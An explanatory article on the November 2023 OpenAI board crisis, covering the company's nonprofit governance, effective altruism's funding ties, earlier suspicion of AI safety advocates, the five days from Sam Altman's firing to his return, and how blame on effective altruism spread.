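# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis and Suspicion of AI Safety Motives

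## OpenAI, effective altruism and distrust of AI safety before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. The directors explained their decision poorly, and many people in technology and politics concluded that members of effective altruism, a movement partly concerned with the danger of an AI catastrophe, had staged a power play.

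Since the crisis, people who propose fairly modest AI rules, such as safety testing or incident reporting, have often been told that the rules are a cover for something bigger. A good deal of that suspicion was already in print by October 2023, the month before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Any claim that the crisis was a turning point therefore needs to account for this earlier criticism.

### A board that owed investors nothing

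OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter account written during the crisis, the founders had also considered a government project and a venture-backed startup. They saw no realistic way to get the government to pay, and they did not want a single profit-making company to control a superintelligence. They therefore chose a nonprofit and aimed to raise $1 billion.

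OpenAI did not have enough money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it would raise them through a new for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees also signed papers accepting that the company's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A big purple box at the top of the paperwork stated this condition.

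The for-profit company's operating agreement included the same priority. Not For Private Gain, a 2025 open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the clause under which the mission and the charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the business, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not tell the board what to do, as Confino (2023) pointed out in Fortune during the crisis. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director in writing, without a formal meeting or warning. A majority could also dismiss the chief executive.

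So OpenAI's founders had deliberately made it possible for a handful of people to fire a successful chief executive against the wishes of everyone with money in the company. Whether the directors could make such a decision stick was another matter. By 2023, Platformer judged, the success of ChatGPT had turned the nonprofit into an afterthought for the company's 700-plus employees. (The 2023 arrangement no longer exists. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has held 26% of a public benefit corporation whose directors it appoints, and investors own ordinary shares.)

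### Effective altruism and its money in OpenAI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Much of it concerns fairly conventional charity, but part of it gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe, largely because of longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority of our time.

The longtermist argument is roughly that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, threatens all of them. Even a small reduction in such a risk could therefore be worth more than a large improvement in the present, and each dollar should go further if few other donors are funding the work. Someone can accept this argument and still doubt that AI poses an existential risk. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists,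 because a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are alive now.

According to Platformer, effective altruist groups funded research on AI's long-term consequences well before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were widely available. They feared that progress would speed up sharply and produce a superintelligence before anyone had prepared for it.

The largest funder linked to the movement was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later founded the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board, which Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, took. He has since described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. A spokesperson, Mike Levine,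 told Politico (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that the money was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment".

Within weeks, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He calculated that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the sum meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, then OpenAI must be getting something other than money from the deal, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. In his view, effective altruists were paying to lend OpenAI their good name, whereas later critics accused them of capturing it.

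### Nine directors become six

In March 2019 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Karnofsky. He left in 2021, Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined, and the board had nine members at the start of 2023. It then lost three members without replacing them: Hurd, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left in March.

When three members left, the board shrank from nine to six, and the votes needed for a majority fell from five to four. The four directors other than Altman and his close ally Greg Brockman could now form a majority on their own. Had the three departing members stayed, the same four would have needed to win over at least one of them. They might have succeeded, but two of the three came from investing and business, and Platformer wrote that by November the board's balance had arguably tilted away from corporate interests.

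Of the six who remained, Helen Toner had the best-documented ties to effective altruism. She came across the movement as a student in Melbourne and later worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. She then worked with Open Philanthropy, where she recommended grants for work on AI policy. In 2019 she joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant. Karnofsky invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board.

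Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, had been a director since at least March 2019. Platformer described her and Toner, but none of the other four directors, as having worked in the effective altruism movement.

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former Facebook executive, also sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, as Politico noted. This business tie is not evidence that D'Angelo was an effective altruist. The same reasoning would make Altman one, because he led a $50 million investment in Asana in 2016.

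The remaining two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Brockman, its co-founder, president and chairman. Neither had a documented affiliation with the movement. Fearing an AI catastrophe did not make someone an affiliate, as Altman himself had signed a public statement in May 2023 warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

Two of the four directors who would vote to remove Altman, Toner and McCauley, had a background in effective altruism. Whatever their motives, two votes were not enough on a board of six. The firing also needed Sutskever and D'Angelo, and anyone who claims the board acted for effective altruism has to explain why those two voted for it.

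### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was probably the world's best-known effective altruist in autumn 2022. He had set out to get rich as fast as possible to give the money away. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers of billions of dollars. A New York jury convicted him on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

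Effective altruism's reputation "cratered", in Platformer's word. Most effective altruists had nothing to do with the fraud, but Bankman-Fried's career made it easy for critics to argue that someone who is sure of doing enormous good may feel entitled to break rules. It also gave writers a convenient way to introduce the movement to new readers. In October 2023, for example, Politico described it as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried".

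OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX failed. The effective altruism movement, which had funded much of the early research on AI risk, became associated with Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud just as newspapers and legislatures were taking up the subject.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The most influential attack on the motives of people worried about AI came in June 2023 from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) applied to AI an old idea from economics about the two groups that wanted Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers stood to make a fortune selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win because, unlike the Baptists, they are not naive. His recent example was the Dodd-Frank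 Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a curb on the big banks but which, he argued, the banks used to their own advantage.

In the AI version of this argument, the Baptists are people who truly expect a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry or interest group shapes rules for its own benefit. The charge had some basis. In May 2023 Altman and other executives had gone before Congress, and many of them had welcomed regulation. Altman had urged lawmakers to require licences for companies working on advanced AI, and OpenAI already had the lawyers to get one.

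Andreessen's argument up to this point treated sincere people as dupes, but he also wrote that some Baptists were bootleggers because universities, think tanks and activist groups paid them. He said AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". "Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. He also wrote that concern about AI risk had grown into a cult with wealthy donors, who had until recently included Bankman-Fried.

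Under this scheme, executives who warn about AI want a cartel, researchers who do so want a salary, and people with nothing to gain are cultists. Since no one who warns about AI can count as credible, the scheme cannot help anyone tell a good warning from a bad one. Andreessen did say that motives were not enough and that the arguments deserved an answer on their merits. He answered that AI is mathematics and code and has no goals, but he soon returned to motives.

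Alan Jacobs, who saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, annotated Andreessen's essay line by line and made two specific complaints. First, one of the links meant to show people being paid to attack AI led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in the technology along with some causes for concern. Second, Andreessen had presented the most extreme proposals, including airstrikes on data centres, as the position of AI's critics in general. The second complaint is more important because later opponents of mild safety rules often argued the same way, by focusing on the most drastic measure any advocate had proposed.

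Andreessen repeated the argument on a podcast in July, saying that big companies "want a government-protected cartel" and were lobbying against both startups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* that Andreessen's firm declined to say which companies he meant, and noted that Andreessen himself sat on the board of Meta. His test of motives is broad enough to apply to him too, as a venture capitalist and Meta director.

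### Accelerationists and the manifesto

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. It took shape on Twitter in 2022, partly in opposition to effective altruism, on which its name is modelled. Many of its followers wrote under pseudonyms and many of their posts were jokes, so its size is hard to judge. The movement turned an argument about risk into a dispute between camps. Its followers saw people who asked for caution as "decels" who wanted to slow everything down, as well as mistaken about the evidence.

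Andreessen, a rich and famous proponent of this outlook, set it out in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) treated it as a political programme. Andreessen argued that AI will save lives and concluded that impeding it "is a form of murder", a line that 404 Media put at the top of its report. He also listed enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people, a gentler position than in his June essay. The list went well beyond proposals to halt AI and included "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and the precautionary principle.

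The manifesto's breadth is what matters most for judging the effect of the OpenAI crisis. A month before the firing, one of the most prominent investors in Silicon Valley was already treating even moderate risk management as part of a campaign "against technology and against life".

This was not yet the consensus even among people friendly to technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that Andreessen had a powerful case about lives saved but spoiled it with his list of enemies.

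### Scientists accuse the laboratories

Prominent researchers were making a similar charge. In late October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and had taught Altman at Stanford, told the Australian Financial Review that the largest technology companies were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" in the hope of bringing on strict regulation. According to Business Insider's summary, Ng said they wanted to shut down competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with Ng and accused Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and other AI chief executives of "massive corporate lobbying" to keep control of AI in a few hands.

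Hassabis denied to CNBC that his company was seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. His denial is limited evidence because he was one of the people accused. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had a better answer. He had left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he called this "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", as Business Insider reported.

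Hinton's reply counts against the strong form of the charge, that fear of extinction is a corporate invention. It doesn't count against the weaker form, that the fear is sincere and some companies find it useful, which could easily have been true. LeCun had an interest in the dispute too, since Meta was giving its language models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) contrasted Ng's view with that of Altman, his former student, who had signed the extinction statement. VentureBeat described a wider split among people who had been defending their field together a year earlier, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on one side and Ng and LeCun on the other.

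None of these scientists was talking about effective altruism in particular. Their target was the companies, OpenAI included.

### Politico's report on the congressional fellows

On 13 October 2023, Politico published an article linking the effective altruism movement, its money and AI companies. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first group. The three senators leading work on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing scheme for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

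The fellows were part of a larger pattern of grants. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million over two grants. In the spring of 2023 it had also given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long-standing influence in Washington, for work on AI and biosecurity. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had circulated a detailed licensing proposal. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, and he asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". Open Philanthropy also had personal links to Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board.

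Politico's sources made different accusations about this. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on subjects where their funders had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Horizon's role was to hide the source of the money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, went furthest, saying, "There is an agenda to control the development of large language models".

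Those accused responded to most of the criticism. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns. Both men pointed out that other organisations also pay for congressional fellows, which federal law allows. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND said that Alstott's document had been confidential because it was unfinished.

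These answers were only fairly good on the question of screening. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The answers were stronger on personal profit, since nobody quoted in the article showed that a fellow or a grant-maker had made money from a policy.

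The two sides disagreed about how licensing should be designed. Levine argued that rules for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would burden only rich companies and leave startups alone. That is true for startups that stay small, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would face the burden just as it became a competitor. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which does not fit the idea of a network with a single plan.

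Politico had found many of the fellows' names and postings on Horizon's own website. The arrangement was more obscure than hidden, though a reader could reasonably think that staff helping to write laws should disclose it more prominently. Four days later, a Fortune (2023) newsletter nonetheless described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

Venkatasubramanian's remark about an agenda, published five weeks before the firing, is close to what later became the standard objection to AI safety bills. According to that objection, a limited proposal conceals a plan to control AI as a whole. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to regulate AI for reasons other than extinction, while Andreessen wanted AI left largely unregulated. These critics shared little beyond the belief that people who talked about extinction had some other aim.

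In October 2023 they also suspected Altman, and assumed that OpenAI and the effective altruism movement were working together. Andreessen's "bootleggers" were chief executives who asked for regulation, as Altman had. Politico presented Altman's call for licensing as in line with effective altruists' fears and reported critics' view that it would protect OpenAI from competitors. In that account, OpenAI benefited from the alarm that the movement raised. The assumption did not last the year, because on 17 November two directors with backgrounds in the movement voted to remove Altman.

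## The firing and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

### Friday: the announcement

Around midday in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had made it harder for them to do their job, and they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

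Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Brockman lost the chairmanship and his seat on the board, though the directors expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours. Three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, also left that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

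The board now consisted of the four people who had voted for the firing: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Their legal position was very strong because no shareholder could outvote them. The three who did not work at OpenAI also held no equity in it, so they would not lose money if its value fell. Altman could return only if the directors agreed or a court somehow forced them to take him back.

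The directors had told almost nobody in advance. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the firing one minute before the public did, and other investors found out from social media, according to a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). Nobody on the board contacted those investors over the weekend to explain.

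Microsoft's first response was calm. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) promised to keep working with Murati and her team, and said Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need". Nadella was presumably reassuring Microsoft's customers, but the remark also meant that Microsoft could manage without this board.

### The weekend: two explanations and a share sale

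At a staff meeting after the firing, Sutskever defended it as necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Platformer reported that some employees took this to mean the board thought Altman was developing the technology too fast.

On Saturday, however, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, sent staff a memo about the firing. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed it in full. Lightcap wrote that the board's decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything related to OpenAI's finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

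Lightcap was not a director. He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise", and was relaying what the executives had gathered from several conversations with the board. Still, his memo was the most detailed explanation staff had, and it made the firing look worse. If Altman had done nothing wrong with money, safety or security, many employees could reasonably wonder why the board had fired him without warning over a communication problem.

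Many of them also had money at stake. OpenAI was close to completing a tender offer, in which investors would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm and existing investor, was leading the purchase. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Thrive was also leading investors' efforts to get Altman reinstated.

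Many employees admired Altman, and many were angry that the board had told them so little, so it would be too cynical to conclude that they backed him for the money. But the share sale limits what anyone can infer from their support, because employees who hoped to sell would be better off if he returned. Most also had no way of knowing whether he had misled his directors.

### Sunday: Murati out, Shear in

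On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. He posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge, captioned "First and last time I ever wear one of these." Many people took it as a sign that he was about to get his job back.

Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive on Friday, was planning by Sunday to rehire both Altman and Brockman. During his ouster, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange came out at a trial in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

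The directors refused to take Altman back. That night Sutskever told staff of the decision and said that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would replace Murati. Shear was the company's third chief executive in three days. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted that he had publicly supported a "slowdown" in work on advanced AI. His appointment made it easier to believe that the board had fired Altman for going too fast.

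All four directors also signed a memo to staff. They called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. According to Deccan Herald, they again cited no specific incident.

At about one o'clock on Monday morning, Shear (2023) published a post about his new job, which he had accepted after a few hours' thought. He wrote that Altman's removal had been "handled very badly". He promised that within 30 days he would talk to staff, partners, investors and customers, rebuild the management team, and hire an independent investigator to report on the whole process. He also said he would push for significant changes to OpenAI's governance if necessary.

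He wrote in a postscript that he had asked about the reasons for the firing before taking the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he was not crazy enough to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

Some readers seized on the word "specific", taking it to rule out a quarrel over one product but not a wider worry about Altman and safety. This reading is possible but strained. Shear did not write that safety had nothing to do with the firing, but his next clause says the reasoning was completely different. He was new to the company and had only the directors' word to go on, but his denial is decent evidence of what they told him in private. He was known to be sympathetic to AI safety and would have had little reason to hide such a motive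 from himself, though he might have had reason to hide it from the staff.

### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

Around midnight, after the news of Shear's appointment but before Shear's post, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. He said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and that he looked forward to getting to know Shear.

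The offer weakened the board badly. Until then, an employee who quit in protest would have had to find a new job alone, and any OpenAI shares they held would probably have collapsed in value. Now employees could leave together for a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing hardware and had access to its technology. The board had no legal power to make them stay, and if enough of them left, the directors would control a company with almost nobody to run it.

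The Information reported Nadella's announcement at 12:17 on Monday morning and a staff letter to the board at 6:49. The signatories wrote that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" and were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded that Altman and Brockman return and that the whole board resign after appointing two new lead independent directors. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee.

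More than 500 people had signed when the letter became public. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, put the number at 747 out of 770 by the end of the day; another widely reported count was 745. The Associated Press could not independently confirm that all the signatures came from employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but nobody seriously disputed that nearly the whole company had signed. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

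The company's executives had urged the directors to resign for the sake of stability. In the letter's text, as published in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories accused the directors of replying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", an allegation that did the directors lasting harm.

The letter was one side's account of a private conversation, but Toner did not disown the idea. In December she told the Wall Street Journal that a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to intimidate her by warning that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign at once. Robison (2023) summarised the interview for Fortune in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* and reported Toner's view that even the destruction of OpenAI might "align with the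 mission".

The remark correctly described how the founders had set up OpenAI. The directors' duty was to see that AGI benefited humanity, and closing the company could serve that end in some circumstances. But the directors had not told anyone what Altman had done that could justify such a risk. The remark must have sounded reckless to employees with jobs and perhaps some shares to lose, and it fitted the idea that the board cared more about some larger cause than about OpenAI.

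### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever also signed the letter. He had helped to fire Altman on Friday, and on Sunday night he had announced that Altman would not return and had signed the directors' memo. On Monday he apologised publicly. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote (Fortune, 2023), and he promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. The Irish Times reported that staff had been pressing him all weekend to change his position.

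Sutskever was now threatening to leave unless every director resigned, including himself, though he did not say he would give up his own seat. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a legal majority without him, with three of the four seats. But he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI and whom its researchers knew as a colleague. Without him, the other three were outsiders trying to govern a workforce that had rejected them.

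The board held out anyway. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the board was ready to test whether employees would really quit. It had some reason to doubt that they would. Signing a letter required little sacrifice, but employees who moved to Microsoft would have left behind shares they had hoped to sell within weeks. Most of them surely preferred getting Altman back to carrying out their threat.

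The directors could lose a great deal even if only some of the staff left. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had offered to match the salaries of OpenAI researchers, and other rivals were approaching them too. Customers were asking Anthropic and Cohere, another AI company, about alternatives in case the crisis dragged on. Venture capital investors were looking into legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to resign after less than a day in the job.

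Microsoft was under much less pressure. Nadella said in interviews on Monday that he would support Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft. Altman could therefore wait, but the directors needed to settle the dispute quickly because OpenAI might lose people and customers every day it continued. Late that evening Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning.

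### Tuesday night: the settlement

Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time (22 November on the east coast), OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair an initial board. Its other members would be Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and Brockman would return to the company.

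Altman got his job back, but the outgoing directors won concessions in return for leaving, according to Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). One of the four directors who had fired him remained on the board, and the agreement included an independent investigation of the events that led to the firing. Neither Altman nor Brockman was on the initial board. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) reported that, according to a source who spoke to The Verge, this board's only purpose was to choose a larger one of up to nine people.

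These concessions make sense because Altman's supporters could ruin the company but could not lawfully replace its directors. Only the directors could do that without a court fight, so they still had some bargaining power on Tuesday. The concessions were limited, though, because Taylor and Summers, who had no part in the original decision, could together outvote D'Angelo.

Shear, who had been chief executive for about 72 hours, said he was glad to have been "part of the solution". At the end of November, in messages to staff, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new board and added a non-voting observer from Microsoft, the investor that had received one minute's notice of the firing. Murati became chief technology officer again. Pachocki and the two other researchers who had left on Friday had already rejoined. "We didn't lose a single employee," Altman wrote. It is therefore not known how many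 of the 747 who had threatened to leave would have done so.

The share sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, at the same $86 billion valuation. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. The crisis delayed the deal until February 2024.

### Why the directors said so little

The directors lost for several reasons, but their silence probably hurt them most. Axios reported that they had not foreseen how strongly employees would support Altman, but had expected him to campaign for his return. Even so, they had no detailed public case ready.

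Some of this followed from how they had planned the firing. Toner later explained that they had thought Altman would go to war with them if he found out, so they told almost nobody outside their legal team. This kept the plan secret, but it also kept them from sounding out the executives, staff or investors whose support they would need on Friday afternoon.

The directors also felt that they could not describe the complaints about Altman without exposing Murati, who had given them much of their information about him, according to a 2025 account by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #12*. Mowshowitz believes the firing was justified, but he found this explanation incomplete because it does not explain why the directors didn't tell Murati herself why they had fired Altman, even as they asked her to run the company. She then turned against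 them, and the staff sided with Altman.

As a result, people who had not made the decision did most of the explaining. Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and Shear ruled out a specific dispute over safety, but neither gave a reason for the firing that outsiders could check. One person answered Shear's denial with, "What was it then? Asking for humanity." Platformer judged that Lightcap's and Shear's statements together "all but" exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story.

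The directors' statements left it unclear whether concerns about AI safety had played a part in the firing. On Friday and again on Sunday, they appealed to OpenAI's mission. This could mean only that a nonprofit board needs an honest chief executive, but people who knew that two of the directors had a background in effective altruism could also take it to mean that the board wanted to slow OpenAI down.

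Toner denied this when she formally left the board at the end of November. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Several people complained under Toner's (2023) resignation posts that she had still explained nothing. A week later, she told the Wall Street Journal that the problem had been a lack of trust, but she declined to discuss the details of what had led to the firing.

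## How the effective-altruism explanation spread through the technology industry

Toner's denial at the end of November came too late to change many minds. For more than a week, investors, executives and columnists had been saying that effective altruists had fired Altman. The idea began as a guess on the first weekend, and by Monday some people were stating it as fact, although nobody had produced direct evidence that the directors had acted on the movement's behalf.

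### The first weekend

The earliest complaints were about the board's conduct and had little to do with philosophy. During a call with the directors on Friday afternoon, an OpenAI employee shouted "This is a coup", according to a New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* (2023). Late that day Ron Conway, a prominent investor and friend of Altman's, publicly called the firing a "Board coup" and compared it with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. In a private WhatsApp group of more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, members wanted to know what Altman had done.

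At 7:13 on Friday evening, about six hours after its first report of the firing, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders had been split over AI "safety", which could explain why Altman had left so abruptly. On Saturday, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023), published in Fortune, described what it called one leading early theory. In this theory, OpenAI's nonprofit origins clashed with its commercial success, and this tension overlapped with a wider split in the industry between "accelerationists" and "doomers".

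Some reporting supported this theory. A person with direct knowledge of the matter had told Bloomberg that Altman and the board clashed over the pace of development, how OpenAI sold its products and how to reduce potential harms. Several current and former employees had told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Altman and Brockman could be too aggressive about starting new products.

But none of it concerned effective altruism, which Lichtenberg and Ivanova did not mention. If the directors had fired Altman over safety, they would have been doing, however clumsily, roughly what OpenAI's founders had set the board up to do. According to the effective-altruism explanation, they were also serving an outside movement's agenda, which made the firing a takeover.

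Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was among the first well-known executives to link the firing to effective altruism (EA). He posted less than 48 hours after the firing, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board*. If this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", Armstrong wrote, the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue.

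Armstrong qualified his claim with "if", but his phrase made effective altruists, AI safety researchers and people who want to slow AI development sound like one faction with one plan. Andreessen's manifesto had done much the same a month earlier. Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI, many AI safety researchers have never belonged to the movement, and people in either group may want better testing without wanting AI development to slow down.

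### From a guess to a fact

On Monday 20 November, Roberts (2023) compared OpenAI with FTX in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. He wrote that a hot startup founded by a man named Sam had collapsed in scandal a year earlier, and that it had now happened again. He admitted that the shared name was a coincidence and that the two men were wildly different, but argued that the real overlap was both companies' link to effective altruism.

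Roberts was fairly careful about the link, though readers who saw only the headline would have missed his doubts. He wrote that "at least two" directors had ties to the movement, but that it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to it and hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the crisis. He still thought it a safe bet that the episode would make the movement even less popular.

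In an opinion article published by The Information by the same Monday, Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" for possibly setting back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. He disclosed that he had been OpenAI's first venture investor, and he mocked "fancy titles" like Toner's at Georgetown. The opening of the article attributed the movement's "religion" to the board members as a group and gave no evidence beyond Toner's job title.

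The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), published after the staff letter and before Altman's return, made the fullest case. An OpenAI executive had said that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, so the article argued that the board's complaint about Altman's candour looked like a pretext. It found another motive in a belief that all four directors seemed to share, to varying degrees, that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. The article called this belief a key tenet of effective altruism and concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI".

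The Daily Beast's argument depends on a partial quotation from Lightcap's memo. It quoted him ruling out malfeasance but omitted that, in the same sentence, he also ruled out anything related to OpenAI's safety practices, which counts against its theory. It also cited Shear's frightening remarks about AI as evidence of what the directors wanted, without mentioning his statement that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. Malfeasance and ideology were also not the only possible explanations, because a chief executive can mislead his board without breaking any law or falsifying accounts.

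Towards the end, the article moved from Toner's employer to Georgetown University's financial links with China, and then to industrial espionage. It gave no evidence connecting any of this to the firing.

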